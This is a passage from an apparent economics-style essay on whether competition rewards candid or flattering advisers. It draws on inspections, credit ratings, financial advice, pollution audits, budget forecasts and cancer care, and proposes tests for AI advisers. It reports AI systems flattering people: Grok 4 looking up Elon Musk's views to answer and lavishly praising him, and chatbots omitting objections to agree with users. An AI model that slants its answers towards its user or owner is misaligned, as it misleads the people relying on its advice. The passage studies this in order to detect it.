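Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead a "race to the bottom", because their pass rates rose faster than those of established garages as the number of rivals increased. But with no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established ones. By the paper's estimates, new garages would need more than four nearby rivals to become the more lenient group, and the average was 1.6. So in most places, a driver looking for an easy test would have done better at an established garage.

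### Advisers who disagree when disagreement pays

The market for financial advice is a better test than vehicle inspections of whether buyers can get good advice when bad advice would hurt them. A saver who gets bad advice may retire with much less money, while a driver whose car wrongly passes inspection loses almost nothing.

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained testers to present different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that suited the advisers' financial interests, such as chasing returns (buying whatever has recently gone up). Others didn't suit those interests, including portfolios of index funds, which track a whole market and charge very low fees.

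The advisers tended to encourage clients to chase returns and to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had low-fee, well-diversified funds. A consistently candid adviser would have warned the clients who chased returns and told those with well-diversified funds to keep them.

The second group of clients arrived with a sensible plan, and the advisers told them to change it, although praising it would have been the easiest way to please them. A preference for agreeing with clients does not easily explain this. The advisers agreed or disagreed depending on which was profitable.

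Over time, the cost to a client can be large. For example, $100,000 that earns 6% a year before fees would grow to about $315,000 in 20 years with an annual fee of 0.1%, but to about $260,000 with a fee of 1.1%. A client has good reason to avoid losing $55,000, but the loss doesn't appear on any bill, and a client who never sees what the cheaper fund would have earned may remain satisfied with the adviser.

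The study compared the advice that different clients received, not markets with different numbers of advisers, so it can't show whether competition made the advice worse. It does show that bad advice can survive in a market where customers bear the loss and are free to leave. An AI adviser that earned commission on the products it recommended would have the same incentive as these advisers, and its developer could increase sales by making it persuasive instead of agreeable.

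### Where rivals made verdicts more accurate

Competition has also improved some ratings. A.M. Best was the incumbent agency rating insurers' ability to pay claims when S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008) measured the ratings' accuracy by comparing them with a model of what each insurer's rating should be. Becker and Milbourn report that the move from one agency to two improved the content of the ratings. This result depends on the model being right.

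A second agency helped in this case, but a third seems to have done harm in corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn suspect that reputation works best when competition is modest. Some theories support this, because customers can't punish an agency for losing its reputation unless they can switch to another, and an agency won't care about its reputation if rivals have competed away all the profit. Two markets are too few to establish a pattern, though, and insurers may differ from other companies in ways unrelated to the number of agencies.

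Becker and Milbourn also cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition had positive effects among the analysts who assess companies' shares. Institutional investors use these analysts' recommendations and pay for them indirectly, while the companies being assessed don't pay. An analyst who flatters a company therefore risks losing the investors who pay, whereas a rating agency that flatters a borrower pleases its paying client.

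Share analysts also get feedback much faster than rating agencies do. If an analyst forecasts quarterly profits for 15 companies, investors can check 60 forecasts a year. Agencies often first rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures, and only about 1% of the companies in the Fitch study defaulted within three years. An investor who followed 100 ratings for three years would expect to see about one default, far too few to tell a careful agency from a careless one. Since share analysts differ from rating agencies in both who pays them and how quickly their predictions can be checked, we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the better result.

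The evidence from government credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient, so a lenient rival doesn't always lead other agencies to raise their ratings. Evidence also suggests that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

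### The Gujarat experiment: changing who chooses and pays

The studies of ratings and inspections are observational, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed a market. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

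Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with this system, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, it was the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation. The experiment included 473 plants in the industrial areas of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 under a new system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before.

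The new system made four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. An auditor could no longer win a client by promising a good report, or lose one by giving a bad one.
- The auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit, so they had no need to save money by skipping the work.
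- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. An auditor who invented a reading could now expect somebody to compare it with a real one.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. A false reading just below the limit was convenient because it cleared the plant without making it look implausibly clean. The regulator therefore learned very little from the reports it received.

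Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and they falsely declared far fewer plants compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution. That reduction matters more than the honest reports, which might have led only to more paperwork or to plants finding another way round the rules. It suggests that some plants had been polluting because buying a false report cost less than cleaning up.

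The experiment tested all these changes together, so we can't tell which ones were necessary. Random assignment alone might have removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, but they could still have skipped the measurements. Auditors might have been deterred from inventing readings if repeat measurements were the only change, but the plant could still have chosen the most accommodating auditor. The auditors were not yet receiving the bonus during the first year, so it can't explain any improvement in that period.

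The experiment took away the plants' power to choose their auditors, which is a stronger change than reducing the number of competitors. It did not compare many auditors with few. It also needed a regulator with the authority to make plants accept an auditor they hadn't picked. Nobody has that authority over a person who asks a chatbot for advice at home, though an employer or a government could impose a similar rule on itself when it buys an AI adviser.

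### Who loses when the verdict is too favourable

Whether these results apply to AI advice depends largely on who bears the cost of a false approval:

| Market | Who pays for the verdict | Who relies on it | Who loses if it is too favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | The borrower | Investors and regulators | Mainly investors |
| Emissions tests | The driver | The state | People who breathe the air |
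| Pollution audits under Gujarat's old system | The plant | The regulator | People who live nearby |
| Financial advice | The client, partly through fund fees | The client | The client |
| AI advice on a private decision | The user | The user | Mainly the user |
| AI advice used to convince others | The user or their employer | A board, a regulator or voters | Often those others |

The driver and the plant knew why they wanted a false verdict. When a dirty car passes, its owner avoids a repair bill and breathes only a tiny share of the extra pollution. A couple who ask an AI system whether to buy a house with cracked walls have no such reason to want a false answer. They may enjoy hearing that the house is sound, but if they buy it and the answer was wrong, they will be living in an unsound house.

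A rough rule shows how much the share of the loss matters. Suppose an agreeable adviser raises the chance of a bad outcome by *p*, the outcome would cost *L* in total, and the principal would bear a share *k* of that cost. If agreement is worth *a* to the principal as a pleasure, the candid adviser is the better buy when

*kpL* > *a*

If the agreeable adviser raises the chance of losing $10,000 by five percentage points, that adds $500 to the expected loss. Someone who would pay $50 for the pleasure of agreement should still choose the candid adviser if they bear more than a tenth of the loss. The couple bear all of it, so they should choose the candid adviser. A manager spending the company's money might bear only 2%, through a smaller bonus, and would prefer the agreeable adviser even after thinking it through.

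The inspection studies therefore apply most directly to managers and officials who need an adviser's approval to persuade someone else. A project head who is allowed to choose the AI system that will assess the project for the board is in much the same position as a plant in Gujarat choosing its auditor. The project head may understand the risks and still look for a system that will play them down. Making the adviser's track record easier to check wouldn't remove that motive, although it might if the board could see the record too.

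The studies of inspections and ratings probably exaggerate the danger for private decisions. New York fixed the price of an emissions test, so garages couldn't compete on price and had to compete on other things, above all the result. AI companies can compete on price, speed or how well their systems write code. A user may put up with some unwelcome advice from the system that is best at everything else.

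But the financial advice study gives a reason not to rely too much on the buyer's own interest. The rule above requires the principal to know *p*, the extra risk that comes with the agreeable adviser. Savers who don't notice an extra fee have no reason to switch advisers to avoid it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension, a diet or a lawsuit may also be unable to tell that the answer is slanted. If so, their wish for accuracy gives developers little reason to provide it.

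The difference between older and newer cars also matters for private users. Competition made garages more lenient only with the tests that were easy to manipulate. Similarly, in the steelman from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI companies slant only the advice that customers can't check. An overall accuracy score could easily miss this slant.

When bad advice takes a long time to cause harm, the harm can also fall on third parties instead of the buyer. A minister who approves a sea wall that is too low may have left office decades before it fails, and the people flooded may not have been born when she chose her adviser. Although the adviser works for her, she bears almost none of the loss, so even if she knew exactly how much risk an agreeable adviser added, she would have little personal reason to pay for a candid one.

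## Judging advice that cannot be checked for years

Even if the minister planned to live behind her sea wall for the rest of her life, the long delay would weaken the penalty for choosing a bad adviser.

Most people worry less about a loss twenty years away than about the same loss next year, and the distant loss is also harder to trace to the advice. Suppose a woman of 45 asks an AI adviser whether she is saving enough, hears that she is, and finds at 65 that her pension is too small. The adviser may have flattered her, but she may also have divorced, retired early or been unlucky with her investments, and she probably kept no record of the conversation. The benefits of good advice are hard to trace too. If a friend followed a warning and saved more, the friend's comfortable retirement doesn't prove that the warning was needed.

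The outcome also comes long after the customer has chosen or dropped the adviser. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average customer stays for 20 months, and about one in 220,000 remains after 20 years. The adviser may not last that long. OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for less than two years after its release. A customer who discovered in 2045 that GPT-4o had misled her would learn little about the model she was using by then.

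### A break-even rule

The earlier rule for choosing an adviser compared the pleasure of agreement with the principal's share of the expected loss. A long horizon adds two factors, and candid advice now wins when

*τδᵗL* > *C*

Here *L* is the expected loss that candid advice would save the customer, and *t* is the number of years before that loss would occur. The yearly discount factor *δ* is how much a loss next year matters to her compared with the same loss today. *τ* is the chance that she could trace the loss to the advice, and *C* is what the comfort of agreement is worth to her. The rule is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented.

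Suppose the comfort is worth 20, the loss is 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the loss would come after one year and she has an 80% chance of tracing it, it counts for 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720, so the candid adviser wins. If it would come after twenty years and she has a 10% chance of tracing it, it counts for only 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ × 1,000, or about 12, so the agreeable adviser wins. The lower chance of tracing the loss reduces its weight by a factor of 8, and the longer delay reduces it by a further factor of about 7.4, so the two contribute about equally.

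Small changes can reverse the twenty-year result:

| Change to the twenty-year case | What the loss counts for | Adviser that wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Agreeable |
| Comfort is worth 10 instead of 20 | 12 | Candid |
| The loss is 2,000 | 24 | Candid |
| The discount factor is 0.95 | 36 | Candid |
| The chance of tracing is 80% | 97 | Candid |
| The customer bears a tenth of the loss | 1.2 | Agreeable |
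| The chance of tracing is 80%, but she bears a tenth of the loss | 9.7 | Agreeable |

If the customer has an 80% chance of tracing the loss, the candid adviser wins at any horizon up to about 35 years, compared with about 15 years if the chance is 10%. Over much longer periods, the discount factor matters most. At fifty years, a loss the customer is certain to trace counts for only 5 with a discount factor of 0.9, but 77 with 0.95.

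The rule also counts comfort only once, although someone who checks her pension plan every year can enjoy good news each time. If each of twenty yearly reassurances were worth 20, together they would be worth about 176 in today's terms. A loss of 1,000 in twenty years would count for only 122, even if she were certain to trace it to the advice.

Tracing matters only because the rule describes a customer who judges advisers by their results. An inadequate pension harms her whether or not she knows what caused it. If she understood beforehand that the agreeable adviser would cost her 1,000 in twenty years, she would count the full 122 and pay 20 to avoid it. Poor tracing therefore prevents customers from learning by experience, but they can still work out in advance that they need a candid adviser.

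### Official forecasts are rosier further ahead

Government budget forecasts allow a partial test of whether advice becomes more agreeable as the horizon lengthens. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. These were the average errors:

| Years ahead | Budget forecast too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth forecast too optimistic by (percentage points) |
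|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Any forecaster will make bigger errors further ahead, but an unbiased one should be too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. The official forecasts tended to be too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about the size of those countries' average deficits, so both governments in effect kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

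These forecasts affected decisions. In 2001 the White House's projection of nearly $5 trillion in budget surpluses over ten years helped it persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of $5 trillion.

Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking, and his other results fit this explanation. Forecasts were more optimistic when the economy was far above or below its trend, which is when it is hardest to tell whether conditions will last. Officials tended to expect booms to continue and slumps to end quickly. When output was 3% above trend, budget forecasts were more optimistic by about 0.3% of GDP one year ahead and about 0.9% three years ahead.

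Other explanations are possible. A published budget forecast may be a target, which officials set high to discourage overspending even though they expect to miss it. Many of the European records also run only from 2001 to 2009. Officials who made forecasts for 2009 in 2006 missed the financial crisis, while those who made them at the end of 2008 could take it into account. The crisis could therefore explain part of the increase in optimism at longer horizons.

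The evidence that forecasts lean towards what politicians want is stronger. European Union rules required euro countries to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of the countries that broke this limit forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below it, and some did so even then. In Frankel's data, forecasts from countries under these rules became especially optimistic during booms. He also cites a study of Japan, where official growth forecasts 16 months ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points on average and less accurate than private ones.

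Difficulty in tracing errors can't explain this optimism, because governments publish their forecasts and anyone can compare them with the results three years later. With the invented numbers above, a loss three years away that everybody could trace would count for 729. A more likely reason is that the politicians who benefit from a rosy forecast often don't face the consequences. A finance minister can use one to avoid raising taxes this year and leave the deficit to a successor.

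Budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, by contrast, were too pessimistic on average. Canada may have forecast cautiously to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. This lends some support to Shulman's idea that fear of blame can make leaders welcome warnings, at least when voters will notice a shortfall.

Chile's forecasts also avoided over-optimism, even during booms. Frankel credits a 2000 reform that had independent expert panels estimate the long-run trends behind the budget. But his data on Chile's one-year forecasts go back to 1977, and those forecasts were mostly not over-optimistic, so the panels can't explain the whole record.

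### Doctors who leave room for hope

Patients with incurable cancer suffer most of the harm from misleading advice about treatment, so they have a stronger personal reason than a finance minister to want the truth. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can extend these patients' lives by weeks or months and may relieve symptoms, but it can't cure them.

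Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked how likely the patients had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Only "not at all likely" counted as an accurate answer. By that standard, 69% of lung cancer patients and 81% of colorectal cancer patients were wrong or unsure. Patients who thought more highly of their doctors' communication were more often wrong:

| Patient's rating of doctors' communication (out of 100) | Lung cancer patients without an accurate answer | Colorectal cancer patients without an accurate answer |
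|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjusting for education, ethnicity and other differences, Weeks and colleagues found that the odds of an inaccurate answer were 1.9 times as high among patients who gave a perfect score as among those who gave less than 80. Optimistic doctors may have earned better ratings, but the study has no record of what the doctors said. Hopeful patients may also rate everyone more generously, and some may have understood the truth without wanting to say it to a stranger.

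The doctors need not have lied, since Weeks and colleagues cite research showing that cancer specialists usually do tell patients when a disease is incurable. In one close observational study, patients and doctors both moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, and this focus on treatment encouraged false hope. An AI adviser could also encourage false hope by mentioning a serious risk in one sentence and then spending a page on how to carry out the plan.

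False hope can change what patients choose. Earlier studies found that patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but would refuse the same treatment if it offered substantially longer life without a cure. Experience didn't clearly correct false hope, since patients who had finished their first course of chemotherapy were not significantly less likely to think that it might cure them.

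A more recent study suggests that the pattern has lasted. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* followed 986 patients between 2020 and 2023 and found that 74% had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them. Patients who expected better survival and quality of life were more satisfied with their cancer doctors, though this too is only an association.

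In an experiment reported in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos, each about four minutes long. In each video, an actor played a doctor advising a woman who was too ill to be a good candidate for more treatment. One doctor told her plainly that no further treatments were available. The other added vague remarks about possible future treatment if she became stronger. Both doctors made five sympathetic statements and used the same body language, and the actors swapped roles for different patients.

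After watching the videos, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one and 21 had no preference. Sixty-three considered the more optimistic doctor trustworthy and 73 considered him able, compared with 39 and 50 for the other doctor. A sympathetic manner did not prevent lower ratings for unwelcome content, which was also true in the imagined quarrels that Cheng and colleagues tested. Before the videos, the same patients had reported no significant preference for optimistic over realistic messages, so asking them what they wanted would have done little to predict their choices.

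The order of the videos mattered about as much as the message. On a scale where zero is the most compassionate and 50 the least, these were the median scores:

| Doctor's message | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| More optimistic | 19 | 10 |
| Less optimistic | 26 | 17 |

Patients who saw the optimistic doctor first and the candid doctor second gave the candid one a slightly better score. Tanco and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear difficult news more than once to accept it, though they caution that other video studies have not always found this effect. If the explanation is right, a test that gives each adviser a single conversation will exaggerate how much candour hurts an adviser's ratings in the long run. The patients were also judging strangers on film, and they might have marked down a doctor they had trusted for years less for telling them the truth.

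*The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome*, a follow-up trial by Tanco, Azhar and colleagues (2017), tested what happens once patients learn the outcome. In the trial, 128 patients with advanced cancer watched a video of a doctor who was either more or less optimistic, then read that the patient in the video had got worse. Those who had seen the more optimistic doctor became less likely to choose him for themselves or their families, although they thought him just as compassionate as before.

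Outcome feedback can make people less willing to choose an adviser who gave them false hope. But the bad outcome also lowered patients' overall impression of the candid doctor and their ratings of his professionalism, even though he had given no false hope. A candid adviser may therefore gain less from being right than expected. The patients in the trial also read about the outcome within one session and had lost nothing themselves. Outside the trial, a patient may have only weeks to live by the time she realises that her doctor was too hopeful, and she may never choose another.

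Ratings can affect doctors long before anyone can check their advice. Weeks and colleagues warn that as hospitals measure patient satisfaction more closely, honest cancer doctors may receive lower scores. AI developers who train on users' ratings also collect them when users know how the advice felt but not how it turned out.

### When people want the bad news

Patients can do little about the news in the cancer studies, and people may avoid bad news mainly when they can't use it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease with no cure, who decline the genetic test for it. Someone who declines can keep hoping and loses no chance of a cure. But she gives up a result that could help her decide when to retire or whether to have children.

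Declining a test also differs from choosing a flatterer, because the person gets no answer rather than a false one. Customers could therefore use a candid AI adviser for tax returns and recipes but never ask it about the subjects they fear. No one could tell from its overall market share that they were avoiding its warnings.

Many long-run problems are easier to fix than Huntington's disease, and early warnings can be more useful than late ones. A woman who learns at 40 that she will be $100,000 short when she retires at 70 can close the gap by saving about $1,500 more each year, if her savings earn 5% a year. If she learns it at 60, she needs to save about $8,000 more each year. In the break-even rule, an early warning increases *L*, the loss that candour can prevent, and doubling *L* was enough in the twenty-year example. A long horizon therefore makes candid advice more valuable, but also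 makes that value harder to notice.

Hart and colleagues found that people chose unwelcome information when it helped them reach a goal, and some cancer patients seem to think similarly. Tanco and colleagues cite a survey in which 220 British cancer patients said the content of bad news mattered more to them than how supportively the doctor delivered it. In the 2015 trial, 22 patients preferred the less optimistic doctor, which also shows that some people want a plain answer even when it offers little hope.

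This suggests that an AI adviser should attach each warning to something the customer can do. "You will run out of money at 78" may only frighten her, but adding "unless you save another $125 a month" keeps the warning just as candid and gives her a reason to keep listening. The adviser would have to resist inventing remedies for problems that have none, unlike the optimistic doctor in the videos, who did roughly that.

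### Building a record before the outcome arrives

A customer can start checking long-run advice before the final outcome is known. A forecast for 2070 usually implies something about 2030, so a minister told that a sea wall will be high enough for fifty years can ask how much the sea should rise in the first five. If such milestones raised the chance of tracing the loss from 10% to 20% in the twenty-year example, the loss would count for 24 instead of 12, enough to make candour the better strategy.

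Frankel's results show why the milestones have to be part of the long-range forecast itself. Budget forecasts for one year ahead were too optimistic by an average of 0.2% of GDP, and a customer who checked only those might have thought the forecasters reliable. For three years ahead, the average error was 1.5%. Accuracy about the next year was therefore a poor guide to candour about even two years later.

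Successive forecasts of the same event can reveal a bias sooner. On Frankel's averages, a government's forecast of its 2030 budget would be too optimistic by 1.5% of GDP in 2027, 0.8% in 2028 and 0.2% in 2029. Anyone who kept the old forecasts would see it get worse by 0.7 points and then by another 0.6 before the true figure arrived. (This is only approximate, because fewer countries published forecasts for the longer horizons.)

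One downward revision proves little, since an honest forecaster also lowers a forecast after bad news. But over many forecasts, honest revisions should go up about as much as down. If they nearly always go down, the forecaster could have predicted them and should have included them from the start. A saver can apply the same test to an adviser that keeps postponing the date when she can afford to retire.

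Some early results mislead, though. An adviser that encourages a customer to put all her savings into shares may look brilliant after two good years, because riskier investments usually earn more while the market is rising. A candid adviser that recommended caution would look worse until the market fell. Checking early helps only if the result is evidence of whether the advice was sound, and a couple of years of profits are very weak evidence.

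### AI advice about the long run

In one decision in Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot experiment, participants divided money between a savings account and a real investment fund, and received the proceeds a year later. In another, they forecast what $100 invested in the American stock market would be worth after three years. The ordinary chatbot tended to move people away from their first leaning, and this tendency did not differ significantly between financial decisions and others, which is mildly reassuring about sycophantic advice on money.

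The experiment provides much less evidence about whether people would keep a candid adviser, because Conlon and Schwardmann had participants judge the chatbot about a year before they could learn how their investment had done. Nobody's pay depended on the accuracy of the three-year market forecast. In the decision about climate change, participants stated how much money they would accept instead of paying for a one-tonne reduction in carbon dioxide, but an error in the wording appears to have reversed their answers.

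Investment advice may be a case where AI agreement does lasting harm. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 paper by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann as an example of biased AI advice. Its title, *Biased Echoes: Large Language Models Reinforce Investment Biases and Increase Portfolio Risks of Private Investors*, states its conclusion. If the conclusion is right, investors might not discover the harm until the next crash, and riskier portfolios could make the advice look good before then. Evidence about portfolio risk can't show whether investors would leave the adviser after a loss.

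None of the main chatbot experiments waited for a long-run outcome and then let people choose an adviser again. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest, which followed people for three weeks and studied personal conversations, not investments or careers. It is therefore unknown how many customers would leave an AI adviser over advice that failed years later, or would return to one whose unwelcome warning proved correct.

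Such a study could start with the investment decision. After the year ended, researchers could show participants what the chatbot had said and what the money had earned, then ask which chatbot they wanted for the next investment. Reminding only half of the participants what the chatbot had said would also let researchers measure how much difference it makes to trace the result back to the advice. For advice whose results take decades, they could describe the outcome immediately, as the follow-up cancer trial did. That would show how people respond to learning that an adviser was wrong, but it would leave out the years in which real customers forget the advice or change advisers.

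## Choosing and testing an AI adviser that will deliver bad news

An organisation can keep records for decades, so it can find out more easily than most people which adviser was wrong. Its software buyers, who often have no stake in the plans under review, can test several systems and choose the best one even if their colleagues won't enjoy using it. They can also estimate what mistakes cost. If a retailer loses $2 million on every new shop that fails, an adviser that prevents one failure every four years is worth $500,000 a year, which would pay for a lot of testing.

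But organisations also buy advice to support decisions they have already made. A manager who wants a report to persuade the board, or to defend the decision if a new shop fails, may know how to phrase the question to get a more favourable answer.

### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a Harvard Business Review experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip company, and privately forecast its share price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to discuss the share in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, after which everyone made a new forecast.

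The executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts turned out less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion group's turned out more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

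ChatGPT may have encouraged hopeful investors, but it could also have been too optimistic with everyone. It had no live market data and may have predicted that a rising price would keep rising. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models given past returns extend trends too far and make forecasts that are too high. People become less optimistic when asked to spread a forecast over several ranges of returns, but according to a talk summary from Princeton (2026), the same request didn't help the models, and telling them about that research did little. A buyer who tested an adviser only for flattery would miss this error.

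The finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because all the forecasts concerned one share in one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the ChatGPT group's forecasts would probably have been the more accurate ones. The shift towards optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone. The executives also didn't choose their adviser, so the experiment can't show that they preferred an optimistic one.

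### An adviser that looked up its owner's opinion

An AI adviser may also lean towards its owner's views. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model called Grok 4. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer (*Grok*, 2025). Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok ran similar searches when asked about abortion and free speech, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

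Grok's system prompt instructed it to find sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and so looked for his views when asked for its own. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok looked up its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

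xAI's explanation was much the same as Willison's. The company said that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then tried to align itself with xAI by finding out what the company or Musk thought. xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

In November 2025 Grok began to give Elon Musk extravagant praise. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists claims that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok into it. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* objected that many of the prompts were open-ended. Both accounts could be true of different posts, but neither establishes why the model was so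 easily prompted to praise him.

A company deciding whether to advertise on X or buy vans from Tesla should find out whether its AI adviser favours Elon Musk's businesses. Any test should therefore include some questions where the adviser's developer has a stake in the answer.

### A government that buys neutrality

A customer as large as the US government can also influence what AI advisers say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily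 see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these rules and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

The government argues that developers sacrificed accuracy to ideology. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Trump told an audience more bluntly that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order doesn't regulate the private market. Its reasoning is that the government should be slow to do so but has a duty not to buy untruthful models itself.

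Critics think the order makes AI more political. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. The order names only one ideology, which the administration opposes, so a vendor might decide that pleasing the administration was safer than trying to be neutral. The White House budget office (OMB) removed some of this slant in its guidance to agencies on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the ban on ideological dogmas but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

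Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the White House's stated aims but objects that the government doesn't enforce them. Vendors can evaluate their own models, and agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation had warned that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, yet the government kept expanding its use of Grok, which xAI was supplying for 42 cents per agency.

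A powerful buyer can use a demand for truthfulness to get either honest answers or agreement with its own views. Asking the models that agencies buy the same questions, before and after the rules took effect, would give better evidence of which one the government is getting.

### What the tests have to tell apart

A buyer who looks only for flattery may end up with an adviser that is wrong in some other way. These are the results to expect from four simplified advisers:

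| Adviser | Same decision, opposite leanings | Correct answer challenged without evidence | Forecasts of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Gives the same advice | Keeps the answer | Too high about as often as too low |
| Flattering | Follows the user's leaning | Gives way | Too high for plans the user likes |
| Contrary | Opposes the user's leaning | Depends on the answer the user wants | Too low for plans the user likes |
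| Optimistic with everyone | Gives the same advice | Keeps the answer | Too high for all plans |

The optimistic adviser passes the first two tests, and only its forecasts reveal its optimism. The contrary adviser may impress a board that is tired of yes-men, but its advice depends on the user's opinion as much as the flatterer's does.

### 1. Ask about the same decision with opposite leanings

You can test an adviser by describing a real decision and ending with the option you are leaning towards, which is to go ahead. You can then start a new chat, with the system's memory of earlier chats turned off, and send the same description but say that you are leaning against going ahead. The facts haven't changed, so the considerations the adviser raises shouldn't change much.

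Conlon and Schwardmann used this method in their survey of models, with a list of 201 considerations, and checked a sample of the automated counts against human ones. They estimated by regression that the ordinary chatbot in their experiment mentioned a consideration about 40% of the time when it supported the user's leaning and 26% of the time when it opposed it. (The paper gives the gap as 29 points because it adds the gap for arguments on one side of the decision to the gap for arguments on the other.) The more flattering version mentioned supporting considerations about 45% of the time and opposing ones about 15% of the time. Since the added flattery came mainly from leaving out objections, a buyer should check closely which objections an adviser omits.

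Most of the work is in preparing the decisions. A buyer who lists five considerations on each side of every decision would need about 17 decisions, or 34 messages, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the ordinary chatbot's. More would be safer, because the considerations in a single reply aren't independent. Someone should write the lists before reading any replies, since it is easy to overlook an objection that the adviser never raised. Testing only the first reply saves time and is still informative. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot did less to moderate people's choices on decisions where its first reply was more supportive.

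Counting can miss differences in emphasis, so the buyer should also ask for the chance of success each time. If the adviser lists the same considerations but its estimate falls from 70% to 45% when the user's leaning changes, it is still following the user.

The test can also raise a false alarm. A user who is leaning against a site may have visited it, so a sensible adviser could treat her doubts as evidence about the site. Adding "I know nothing about this site beyond what I have written here" to both messages rules out that explanation.

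### 2. Challenge a correct answer without new evidence

An organisation can test an adviser by asking it questions to which the organisation already knows the answers. When the adviser gets one right, the tester can object without giving a reason, for example by saying that the finance director disagrees. An adviser that changes a correct tax calculation because the director disagrees will probably also change its assessment of the director's plan.

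Buyers should test each system both as shipped and with an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction is easy to add, but in Naveed and Fain's studies a similar one made the model more accurate under pressure and also less popular. A buyer who adds it therefore shouldn't choose which system to keep by satisfaction scores.

Naveed and Fain also tested whether a model judges the same work differently when the user claims to have written it, or to like or dislike it. A company could submit a business plan once as its own and once as a competitor's. If the adviser finds serious weaknesses only when the plan is presented as a competitor's, it has failed.

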